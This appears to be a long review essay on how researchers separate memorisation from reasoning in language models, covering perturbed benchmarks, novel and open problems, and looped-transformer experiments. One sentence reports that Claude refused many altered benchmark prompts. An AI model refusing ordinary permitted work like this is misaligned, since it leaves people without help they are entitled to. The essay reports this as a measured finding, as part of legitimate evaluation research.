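A small edit that changes a question's meaning can test for recall, and so can a paraphrase. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both, because its models sometimes answered school mathematics problems correctly without writing any reasoning. When the meaning changes, a model that reasons should change its answer, whereas one that memorised would still give the old answer. A paraphrase should not change the answer of a model that reasons, but it may stop a model that memorised from finding the stored answer. If "36 + 59" is changed to "36 + 58" and the model still answers 95, that is much better evidence of recall than a mistake such as 93.

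Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Their score is

```
accuracy × (1 − consistency)
```

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. A model that solves 80% of the puzzles, and then three quarters of those in altered form, scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. A high score suggests memorisation. But a model that has memorised nothing and makes random slips on 20% of all puzzles would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the score needs a comparison with ordinary unreliability. Xie and colleagues also found that training on such puzzles increased both memorisation and accuracy on new puzzles, so a high score does not rule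 out that a model has learned something general.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used templates to make new versions of existing questions. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. They suggested that the original questions may have leaked into the training data, and that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training text and cannot reason logically.

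Many of the differences could be due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 72 and 88 on 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, took this uncertainty into account and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one other, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the original questions as exact. They defend that choice but accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

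*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models. Its analysis accounts for some templates being harder than others, since 50 versions of one question are not independent. Eight models showed a significant change.

The new questions also involved harder arithmetic. One original question involves 62 toys, but its template chooses a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of different sizes, and estimated how often each would get all three calculations in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers like the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall decline of 5.9 points, although it comes from one template. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new versions generally have larger numbers.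 When they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The researchers also tried to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a program and leave the arithmetic to a computer, so it probably had trouble with the larger numbers. Gemma-2b no longer did worse when the prompt had it list the known quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns. All the models they tested were from the original study and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

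The evidence from irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss, because Ivanova and colleagues found that these clauses made every model perform significantly worse. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185, as if every number in the question had to be part of the calculation.

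*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those 117, the three models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

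This shows that current models can ignore a clearly irrelevant detail. Many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous, such as one that gave last month's price for an item whose price was already in the question. But GPT-5.5 chose which clauses to keep, and if language models tend to misread the same clauses, it may have removed the questions that would have exposed this. Another model kept 36% of the same clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the accuracy losses were still insignificant with that larger selection. This reduces the worry but does not remove it, because no human judges checked the clauses.

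Two newer benchmarks avoid some of the trouble with numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) keeps the numbers unchanged and applies 13 fixed transformations to the text of problems from the AIME, an American school competition. The leading commercial models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. All five open-weight models lost accuracy. Some of their errors were failures to read the problem, caused by the way a model splits unusual text into tokens.

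*MemoReason* (2026) tests models on questions about a document after replacing the people and things in it with fictitious ones. When the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, only three did. Recall would produce this pattern, because a remembered answer becomes wrong only when the correct answer changes. But the effect was moderate. On arithmetic questions, six models showed significant drops of 4.7% to 7.2%, so familiarity helped these models but didn't determine most of their performance.

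### Changed rules

Another kind of test keeps the form of a task but changes the rules. In base nine, for example, 36 + 25 is 62, because 6 + 5 is one nine plus two. A model that has memorised ordinary sums will answer 61.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models of the time on base-nine addition and ten other tasks with altered rules. The models did much worse than under the usual rules, but still got a fair number of answers right. The paper also used simpler questions to check whether a model had understood the changed rule, since a misunderstood instruction would otherwise look like a failure to reason.

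A test like this needs a baseline, because a sum has the same digits in base nine and base ten if no column adds up to more than 8. This is true of about 24% of two-digit sums in base nine, so a model that ignores the instruction and adds in base ten still gets those right.

A model that fails the test may still have a procedure for ordinary addition. A pocket calculator that works only in base ten has one, and it would fail too. On the scale from memorisation to meta-strategies, the test measures whether a model can adapt a procedure. Passing is stronger evidence than failing, provided the changed rule is rare in the training text. Arithmetic in bases eight and sixteen is common in programming, so base nine is a better choice.

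### Newly written problems

A problem written after a model's training has ended cannot be in its training text. Researchers used this fact to test o1-preview, whose training data ended in October 2023. They gave it an older mathematics exam and then one that appeared online in May 2024.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a private set of new questions written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a sign that they had overfitted to GSM8K. The strongest models showed little difference.

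The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult, which is as hard to guarantee here as with templates. A newly written problem may also differ only superficially from problems in the training text. A grade-school question about a made-up bakery may need the same three operations in the same order as hundreds of questions the model was trained on. A model that has memorised the pattern of a solution, but not the answer, can get such a question right, so success on new problems is much stronger evidence against recall of the answer than against a heuristic.

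### Very easy problems

A model that solves hard problems by a general method should also solve easy ones. A model that matches questions to familiar examples may fail on easy ones, because people seldom write down very easy questions, or because an easy question resembles a well-known puzzle with a different answer. An example is the small puzzle solvers that fail on Sudoku grids with a single empty square.

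SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions of this sort, many with a trick in the wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's website used to state that they did better than every model tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but that statement is now crossed out.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently models answer easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them or following a simple rule for rearranging symbols. The 544 questions come in groups of four, each made up of a newly written question and its close variants. On a single attempt, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated attempt at every question in a group, and scored 100%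 when one success in several attempts was enough.

Random slips would produce part of this gap. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.97, it gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, and longer runs less often. The models could evidently solve the problems, so their failures look more like unreliable execution than missing knowledge. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these reveal little about whether a model reasons or recalls. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

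### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics rule out recall more fully than newly written ones, because no answer exists anywhere for a model to recall. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of them, chosen so that a computer program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knew one when the set was made. One example is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

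AI systems have since solved many open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Between May and the start of December 2026, AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

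If a model solves a well-known open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, we can rule out recall of the answer, because a forgotten proof is not a serious possibility. The label "open" is less reliable for obscure problems. Binder notes that OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős in October 2025, but that the literature already contained them. A model could have found or remembered those solutions.

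Lucky guessing is not a good explanation either. A system could find a counterexample without much reasoning, by trying many candidates and checking each. But explicit counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results among Binder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of those that people resolved over the past decade. Every step of a general proof has to hold, so a system is unlikely to produce one by luck.

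The solutions may still recombine known techniques. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of the "clever new ideas" in a batch of 372 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Such ideas can be new combinations of parts that are all in the training text, and much of human mathematics works that way. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. By that definition, proving an open conjecture counts as reasoning even if each step is familiar. The proof does not show whether the model devised a new method or chose and combined old ones well, although choosing and combining procedures is already part of a meta-strategy.

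The successes are also a selection. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. The 372 papers therefore cover about 9% of the attempts, and only 63% of those papers are full solutions. The published proofs thus overstate how reliably the model solves such problems, though this does not weaken the case against recall, since even one real solution would be enough. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the problems, so it is hard to judge how much guidance the model received for the rest.

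These results show that a neural network can go well beyond stored answers, but not that having few parameters or repeated layers helps it do so. They come from the companies' strongest models, which can use a great deal of computation while answering, and nobody has compared looped and unlooped versions of a model on the same open problems.

### Three ways to add

The table gives the approximate percentage of addition questions that three hypothetical solvers would answer correctly. The memoriser has stored a random half of all two-digit sums, but can use them only when the question is worded as it was in training. The heuristic user adds each column separately and never carries. The procedure user follows the school method and always carries correctly, but adds each pair of digits correctly only 95% of the time.

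| Test | Memoriser | Heuristic user | Procedure user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums seen in training | 100 | 55 | 90 |
| Unseen two-digit sums | 0 | 55 | 90 |
| Unseen two-digit sums with a carry from the ones | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| New combination: three two-digit numbers | 0 | 22 | 81 |
| Longer problem: two ten-digit numbers | 0 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Longer problem: two twenty-digit numbers | 0 | 0.001 | 36 |
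| Two-digit sum in a newly written word problem | 0 | 55 | 90 |
| Changed rule: two-digit sums in base nine | 12 | 24 | 22, or 90 if it can adapt |
| Very easy two-digit sums, with no carry | 50 | 100 | 90 |

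## Do looped models learn procedures in controlled tasks?

Testing on longer problems is especially useful for looped models in controlled tasks, because researchers know how many steps each problem takes. They train a model on short problems, then give it longer ones and let it repeat its layers more times. If the model has learned a procedure that makes some progress on every repeat, the extra repeats should let it finish the longer problems, but they should do little for a model that has stored answers.

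### From small mazes to large ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this test in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They trained convolutional networks, an older design in which each layer combines information from neighbouring positions, to mark the shortest path through 9×9 mazes. Looped networks trained with 20 repeats then solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and the same networks solved over 70% when run for five more repeats. Unlooped networks of the same effective depth did worse, although they had more parameters. At 44 layers, for instance, they solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, while the looped networks solved 29.7%.

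Another task was to report, at each position in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For 1011, the answer is 1101. In one example, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at a looped network's output after every repeat. The network settled the early digits first and then worked towards the end, much as a person would when counting from left to right.

These networks failed when they ran for much longer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking and proposed two remedies. The original networks read the maze only once, at the start, and then worked only from their internal state, where small errors could build up with every repeat. Once part of the maze was lost from that state, the networks could not recover it. One remedy was therefore to feed the maze back in at every repeat,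 as Geiping and colleagues later did with text.

The other remedy changed the training. They ran the loop for a random number of repeats, then trained the network to finish from the result. This makes the network less likely to learn a step that works only on, say, the fifth repeat.

Networks with both changes, trained on 9×9 mazes, solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Those with only the maze fed back in solved 83%, and those without that change failed. On 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, a network solved 74 after 2,000 repeats, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. On the digit task, networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 97% of 512-digit strings, compared with 0% for the original design.

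Recall can't explain these results, and further tests by Bansal and colleagues make it even more likely that the networks learned a procedure. After a network had solved a maze, they set its internal state to zero, and it solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to the solution for the maze in its input. When they moved the exit two steps closer to the start, it corrected the path within a few repeats.

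However, training does not reliably find such procedures. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 networks of the improved design on the digit task, each from different random starting values. Only two solved more than 90% of the 512-digit strings. These networks kept 32 numbers per position while the originals kept 400, so this was not an exact replication. Wider networks were more likely to learn the task, but their training was more erratic and sometimes failed altogether.

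Bear and colleagues traced the problem to the loop, which let the numbers in the state grow a little on every repeat. They built a version in which each repeat brings any two states closer together, so the loop must settle into one final state. Of 30 such networks, 28 passed 90%. But when this version trained on 9×9 mazes, it often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones, so the researchers used 17×17 mazes instead.

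### Loops against separate layers

Most later experiments use transformers. In Saunshi and colleagues' addition task, one looped layer added 32 numbers almost as well as 12 distinct layers. The training sums had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers, so 32 was not a new length. The looped layer also scored 99.9% on sums of 24 numbers, a length missing from training. Because 24 lies between trained lengths, this doesn't show that the model can add more than 32 numbers.

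Saunshi and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tasks. In the first, the model gets a sequence of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet and must make 32 hops in a row, starting from the last letter. For each hop, it finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In C A B D A, the last letter is A, and the letter after the earlier A is B, so the first hop lands on B. In the second task, the model must solve synthetic mathematics problems by working through a network of calculations and giving the remainder on division by 7.

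The Ouro paper used longer arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + (c − d), evaluated modulo 23. The model had to give the answer without writing any steps. The table shows the accuracy of all these models in percent.

| Task | Block and repeats | Block used once | Block looped | Distinct layers, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hops | 1 layer × 6 | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 1 layer × 8 | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
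| Expressions, 16 operations | 2 layers × 6 | 8.4 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| Expressions, 16 operations | 6 layers × 2 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| Expressions, 24 operations | 2 layers × 6 | 7.5 | 78.0 | 34.8 |
| Expressions, 24 operations | 6 layers × 2 | 20.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 |

Looped models did better here than unlooped models with the same number of parameters in every comparison. When compute was equal instead, the results were mostly close, as they were for addition. On expressions with 16 operations, a six-layer block looped twice did worse than 12 distinct layers.

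The clear exception is expressions with 24 operations, where a two-layer block looped six times scored more than twice as high as an unlooped model with 12 distinct layers, and a three-layer block looped four times reached 92.2%. This is some of the best evidence that fewer parameters can help at equal compute, but the Ouro team ran each model three times and reported only the best run. The unlooped model also fell from 94% to 35% between 16 and 24 operations, so it may have needed more training. If so, the looped models would still have learned faster, which fits the team's conjecture that sharing layers leaves training with fewer solutions to search through.

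The team also tested how many examples a model needs to learn three-step questions about 500 invented people, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's colleague. There are 800,000 possible questions. A six-layer block needed fewer training questions the more times it was repeated, and with four repeats it learned faster than 24 distinct layers. With two repeats, it did worse than the 24 layers when both had 100,000 training questions, but better when both had 120,000. The 24-layer baseline is not very dependable, because with 120,000 questions it did no better than six layers, which the team attributed to chance or poor tuning.

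### Combining facts for the first time

The three-step questions in the Ouro test were new, but the model had already used the same facts in other combinations. Kohli and colleagues asked whether a model can combine facts that it has only seen separately.

The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had about 20 facts, such as "Anna's teacher is Ben", for a total of 40,000, and the training data stated each one individually. They then chose 38,000 of the facts (95%) at random and used them to write 273,600 two-step training questions, about 38% of the two-step questions these facts allow. The remaining 2,000 facts appeared in none of these questions.

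This allows two tests. The easier one has 3,000 new questions about facts from the large group. The harder one has nearly 2,000 questions that use only facts from the small group. If "Anna's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's spouse is Clara" both belong to the small group, the model has to name the spouse of Anna's teacher without having combined either fact with another before. It can't have memorised the answer or learned which of these facts tend to go together.

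Kohli and colleagues trained a block of four layers with one, two, four or eight repeats. With one repeat, the network is an ordinary transformer, and it failed the harder test completely. With two repeats, it needed about 7,000 passes through the data to succeed. With four, it needed about 2,000 and took fewer hours to train, although each example took more computation.

The network with four repeats developed in three stages:

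1. It soon answered the training questions correctly but failed both tests.
2. Much later, it began to answer new questions about facts from the large group.
3. Only when it was nearly perfect on those did it begin to combine facts from the small group.

The jump in the second stage is an example of grokking, in which a network keeps improving after it already answers every training question correctly. Training continues to change the network at that point because it also raises the probability that the network gives to each correct answer. Kohli and colleagues also used weight decay, which favours small parameter values. Memorising the two-step answers requires storing something extra for each of the 273,600 questions, while looking up two facts in turn can rely on the 40,000 facts that the network has to store anyway. The general solution may therefore need smaller parameter values and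 slowly replace the memorised answers. This explanation is plausible, but Kohli and colleagues did not test it by changing the weight decay.

To see what changed inside a network with two repeats, the researchers used the logit lens. It applies the model's output stage to an intermediate layer's state, as if that layer were the last, and shows which answer the state would give. In our example, this would show whether the state at "teacher" gives Ben and whether the state at "spouse" gives Clara.

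In the first stage, the network produced Clara with no readable sign of Ben, as expected if it had memorised the answer. In the second stage, for facts from the large group, Ben became readable and Clara appeared in later layers. In the third stage, the same happened for facts from the small group.

The unlooped eight-layer network, which used the same compute, never reached the third stage. For facts from the small group, Ben became readable only at about the seventh layer, which left almost no layers for the second step. The looped network's advantage therefore seems to come more from sharing layers than from having few parameters.

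Information that can be read from a network's internal state may not affect its answer, so Kohli and colleagues also tested whether the representation of Ben did. They corrupted the part of the question about Anna's teacher, then restored the original internal state at one position and one layer. In the looped network, restoring the state at "teacher" after any layer of the first repeat helped recover the correct answer, so the network was evidently using that state.

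Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of the test in *DiscoLoop*. It had two separate groups of 500 entities, with 5,000 facts about each group and 50 relations shared between them. The training data included all the facts, but its 10,000 two-step questions were only about the first group. That is about two questions for each fact that could supply the first step, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' test. A plain looped network with two repeats correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group but only 8.3% about the second. An unlooped network of the same effective depth scored below 20% on the first group and close to 0% on the second.

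Their experiment also shows the change from memory to procedure. Early in training, the looped network could answer its two-step training questions after one repeat, so it had memorised them. By the end, it needed the second repeat, getting only 8.8% of them right after one repeat and 100% after two.

The network still failed on the second group because of the form in which it passed the intermediate entity to the second repeat. The logit lens showed that, after one repeat, the network had found the correct entity with almost complete certainty in both groups. But while the block receives the standard vector for an entity's token at the start of the first repeat, at the start of the second it received a vector that pointed only partly in the same direction. When Fu and colleagues blended in the standard vector at that point, without further training, accuracy on both groups rose to nearly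 100%.

So the network had the facts and could combine them, but a mismatch between its two steps made it fail the test. DiscoLoop, a design with this correction built in, learned the two-step task almost perfectly. On three-step questions about the second group, it reached about 65%, while the plain looped network stayed near zero.

### Longer chains

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether looped models can follow more steps than they saw in training. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, and trained each network on a curriculum that began with single facts and two-step questions. Once the network answered 95% of new two-step questions correctly, they added three-step questions, and so on until it could no longer reach 95%. Each length had 15,000 training questions. There are 200 × 10¹² possible 12-step questions, so a network can hardly succeed on new ones by remembering the ones it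 trained on.

A network with eight repeats learned chains of up to 16 steps in this way. Most of the training went into the shortest chains. One network, trained with a varying number of repeats, needed more than 1.3 million parameter updates to learn chains of up to four steps, then reached 19 steps with few additional updates. Kohli and colleagues conclude that discovering the rule is the main difficulty and that applying it more times is comparatively easy.

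Looped networks trained on chains of up to 12 steps struggled with longer chains when they used only as many repeats as in training. With extra repeats, a network trained with six managed 14 steps, and one trained with eight managed 19. In the curriculum experiment, networks trained with four or fewer repeats gained nothing from extra ones. Unlooped networks with 8, 16 or 24 layers also could not handle chains longer than those in their training.

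An earlier version of the experiment had seemed far more successful, because networks trained on chains of up to 40 steps still did well at 80. To find out how, Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of a network's internal state during a 60-step question with the corresponding parts from another question. The network's answer depended mainly on the last few relations in the chain.

The data had made this shortcut possible. If two people have the same teacher, every question that goes through their teacher has the same answer for both. After dozens of steps, most starting points have merged in this way, so the last few relations almost determine the answer. The network had used this shortcut to pass a test of longer problems. In the final version, no two entities share a teacher, or a partner in any other relation, so chains never merge and the network has to follow every step.

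### Why extra repeats can spoil an answer

Overthinking also appeared in these chains. Kohli and colleagues measured how strongly a network preferred the correct entity to its closest competitor. This margin grew over the first repeats, peaked and then shrank, whatever the length of the chain. Longer chains had lower peaks, so extra repeats could more easily make their answers wrong. Feeding the input back in at every repeat had prevented overthinking in mazes, but not here. Training with a varying number of repeats slowed the margin's decline.

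A model can overthink even when its procedure is almost right. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked this out for a simplified looped transformer. Its task is to decide which points in a graph (a set of points joined by lines) are connected, directly or through other points. After t repeats, the model's state is

```
H_t = E + g^((3^t - 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) - E)
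```

Here the matrix P spreads information from each point to its neighbours, and the matrix E treats all pairs of points alike. Each repeat triples the number of times P has acted, so three repeats spread information over 27 steps. The model learns the number g during training. If g is 1, E cancels out, and each repeat just spreads information further.

But when training uses a fixed number of repeats, some information may not have arrived by the last repeat. The model can then reduce its average error by shifting its output slightly towards the uniform guess E, which makes g a little smaller than 1. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.9 after three repeats, it is 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, after six and about 0.0001 after seven. As the information about the graph fades, the model begins to predict connections that don't exist.

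In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model with three repeats on paths of four points. It solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six repeats and failed with fewer or more. Training with more repeats brings g closer to 1 and widens the range of repeat counts that work. The formula shows how a bias too small to matter in training can ruin the result of a longer run, but it doesn't apply directly to real transformers because this model lacks feed-forward steps and other standard parts.

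A looped model therefore often needs a good rule for when to stop. Geiping and colleagues stopped when another repeat hardly changed the output probabilities. In the chain experiments, this rule often ended the loop too soon, because the output could stay equally uncertain for several repeats before the network found the answer. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring low uncertainty before stopping.

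A looped model that learns when to stop may not run for longer on harder questions. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained such a model to decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. The training questions needed up to five links. On questions that needed 8 to 12, the model still stopped after about 4.5 repeats on average and did no better than guessing.

The starting values of the parameters also matter. Kohli and colleagues normally set them so that, at first, each repeat leaves the state unchanged. They also trained the same five-repeat network five times with ordinary random values. One run gained nothing from extra repeats, one gained and remained stable, and three gained to varying degrees but then began to overthink.

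### Tasks without a clean repeated step

In most of these tasks, a model can solve the problem by repeating one operation, such as moving along a path, adding another number or looking up the next fact. This suits a looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. The researchers also supplied thousands of examples of the operation and often gave every entity its own token. Ordinary text rarely provides such help. The next step in an argument is often of a different kind from the last, and the reader has to work out what it is. Success on the controlled tasks therefore shows that training can find a procedure when repeating one operation is enough. It is much weaker evidence about problems in which a model must first choose the operations, as a meta-strategy would require.

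Results are weaker on less tidy tasks. Bansal and colleagues also trained networks to find the best move in easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Their two remedies prevented overthinking but raised accuracy by only about four percentage points.

Bear and colleagues tested their looped network on the travelling salesperson problem, where the aim is to find a short round trip through a set of cities. On random problems with 15 cities, the network's trips had an average length of 3.99, compared with 7.5 for random trips and 2.85 for always going to the nearest unvisited city. With 30 cities, twice as many as in training, the network's trips averaged 6.02, compared with 15.0 for random trips and 3.50 for the nearest-city rule. The network had learned something that carried over to larger problems, but its trips were 40% longer than those of this simple rule for 15 cities and 72%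 longer for 30.

Chen compared three tasks that give the model progressively less help. In the graph task, attention could only move information along the links, one link per repeat. A model trained on questions of up to five links solved new ones of up to eight perfectly, provided it had at least one repeat per link. At ten links, its accuracy fell to chance. In another task, the model judged whether nested logical expressions were true. Trained on expressions with up to eight levels, it still got over 90% right at 14 levels.

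Chen also trained some models on the graph task with feedback after every repeat, not just the last. After one repeat, these models answered 65% to 69% of the 12-link questions correctly. The necessary information could not yet have arrived, so they must have used a heuristic based on clues such as the number of links in the graph. They never learned to handle ten links, whereas equally large models with feedback only at the end answered 84% of ten-link questions correctly. Massoli and colleagues had found that feedback after every repeat makes stored facts available sooner, so the same method can help a model recall facts but make it less likely to learn a longer procedure.

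The last of Chen's tasks comes closest to ordinary language. The model reads shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", some of them irrelevant, and decides whether a further statement about two of the people is correct. Guessing would give 50%. The looped model reached 83% accuracy on chains of the lengths it had trained on and 60% on longer ones, and by nine steps it was close to guessing. An unlooped model with about four times as many parameters did about equally well. More repeats did raise accuracy on five-step chains, from 69.8% with one repeat to 81.7% with twelve. But the model had most of its advantage over guessing after the first repeat, before it could have followed the chain one step at a time.

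## Does the effect appear in models trained on ordinary text?

Ordinary text mixes facts, style, arithmetic and argument, and nobody can list the procedures needed to predict it. So researchers compare language models on benchmarks, some of which depend more on stored facts and others more on reasoning. If looping favours procedures, a looped model's advantage over an unlooped model trained on the same text should be larger on the reasoning benchmarks.

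Most published results on looped language models come from benchmarks. These are weaker evidence than tests on longer problems or new combinations, because benchmarks don't cleanly separate recall from reasoning.

### A looped model and its single-pass twin

Geiping and colleagues trained their single-pass control on 180 billion tokens and compared it with the looped model at the same point in its training. The table shows percent accuracy on some of their benchmarks.

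| Benchmark | Twin, one pass | Looped, 32 repeats | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 46.4 | 53.6 | 7.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 27.0 | 29.2 | 2.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 37.3 | 48.8 | 11.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 24.2 | 25.6 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K with chain of thought | 1.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

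The GSM8K figures use strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. With lenient scoring they are 2.2 and 10.2. Either way, the looped model solved about five times as many of these word problems as its twin.

The twin has as many parameters as the looped model but does only about a fourteenth as much computation per token, so adding layers might have raised the GSM8K score as much as looping did.

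In Geiping and colleagues' results, the looped model's gain over its twin is more than three times as large on SciQ as on ARC-Challenge in percentage points, and slightly larger as a share of the twin's score. This is evidence against their interpretation that looping helps most with reasoning. They write that the advantage is especially pronounced on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge, and that the two models are closer on SciQ, which they describe as straightforward recall of scientific facts.

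Apart from GSM8K, these results look more like a general improvement than one concentrated on reasoning. The gain does look more concentrated if scores are measured relative to guessing, which gives 25% on both tests. On ARC-Challenge, the twin was 2.0 points above guessing and the looped model was 4.2 points above it, about twice as far, while on SciQ the distance from guessing grew by only 15%. But the ARC-Challenge ratio is unreliable because both distances are so close to zero, and both models still got about 70% of the questions wrong.

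The team also ran the looped model with a single repeat. Its GSM8K score was zero, and its other scores barely changed between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training. They conclude that everything the model learned in that time went into the repeated block. But the coda was trained mostly on states that had been through many repeats, so it might fail to read a state after one repeat, whatever the other layers had learned. Over the same period of training, the SciQ score fell from 54.1% to 47.1% with one repeat but rose to 93.5% with 32. The model evidently needs its loop for factual questions as much as for mathematics.

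The paper also draws on results from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that a model can answer with or without a relevant fact in the prompt. The looped model scored 38.2% without the fact and 49.2% with it, a gain of 11.0 points. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised fewer facts but can reason better about information in the prompt. Its gain is above the 8.5-point average for the nine unlooped models in the same table, but two of them gained more, Pythia-12b (12.6 points) and one version of OLMo-7B (11.6 points).

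Comparisons with those other models are also hard to interpret. The finished looped model scored 34.8% on GSM8K with chain of thought and 31.4% on MMLU, while one version of OLMo-7B scored 28.9% and 50.2%. One would expect the looped model to be better at mathematics but much weaker on knowledge if the 2025 claim were true. One would also expect this from its training mixture, which was full of mathematics and code, with only enough general web text for basic language skills. A newer model, OLMo-2, did much better than both, scoring 61.9% on GSM8K and 60.6% on MMLU. It was trained on more carefully selected data, with roughly as much computation as the looped model. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training their model took about as much computation per token as training an unlooped model with 32 billion parameters. Multiplying billions of parameters by trillions of training tokens gives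 32 × 0.8 ≈ 26 for the looped model and 7 × 4 = 28 for OLMo-2.

They also report that easier tasks need fewer repeats, with HellaSwag close to its best after eight while GSM8K keeps improving. This would be useful evidence that the extra repeats contribute to reasoning, but a table in the same paper conflicts with the HellaSwag result, showing 45.1% with eight repeats and 65.2% with 32. A difference in scoring may explain this.

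### A run that ignored its loop

The successful model was the third attempt. In the first, the internal states of all tokens became nearly identical, and training stalled. The second seemed to recover from a similar start and kept improving, but it predicted unseen text equally well with one repeat and with 32. According to Geiping and colleagues, the model had learned early to ignore the state from the previous repeat, so each pass started afresh from the input and only the last one affected the prediction.

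For the third attempt, they changed where the layers rescale their vectors and cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth or less of its earlier values. Extra repeats now improved the predictions, and the run soon overtook the second one. The second run had the same small number of parameters, the same large amount of computation and the same kind of data, yet it learned a solution that did not use the repetition. The preference proposed in the 2025 claim is therefore fragile at this scale, because details that made little difference in small models determined whether the loop had any effect.

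### Recall and reasoning in models of equal depth

Saunshi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained 24-layer models, shallower models run once, and versions of the shallower models looped to an effective depth of 24, all on the same 250 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. The reported size of the full 24-layer model varies within the paper, from 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

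The benchmarks fall into four groups. Closed-book questions require facts that are not in the prompt, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The other two groups are short math word problems and "reasoning primitives", which are tiny artificial puzzles about variables.

To compare the groups, the team measured how much of the difference between a shallow and a deep model looping makes up:

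```
% Gap = 100 × (looped - shallow) / (deep - shallow)
```

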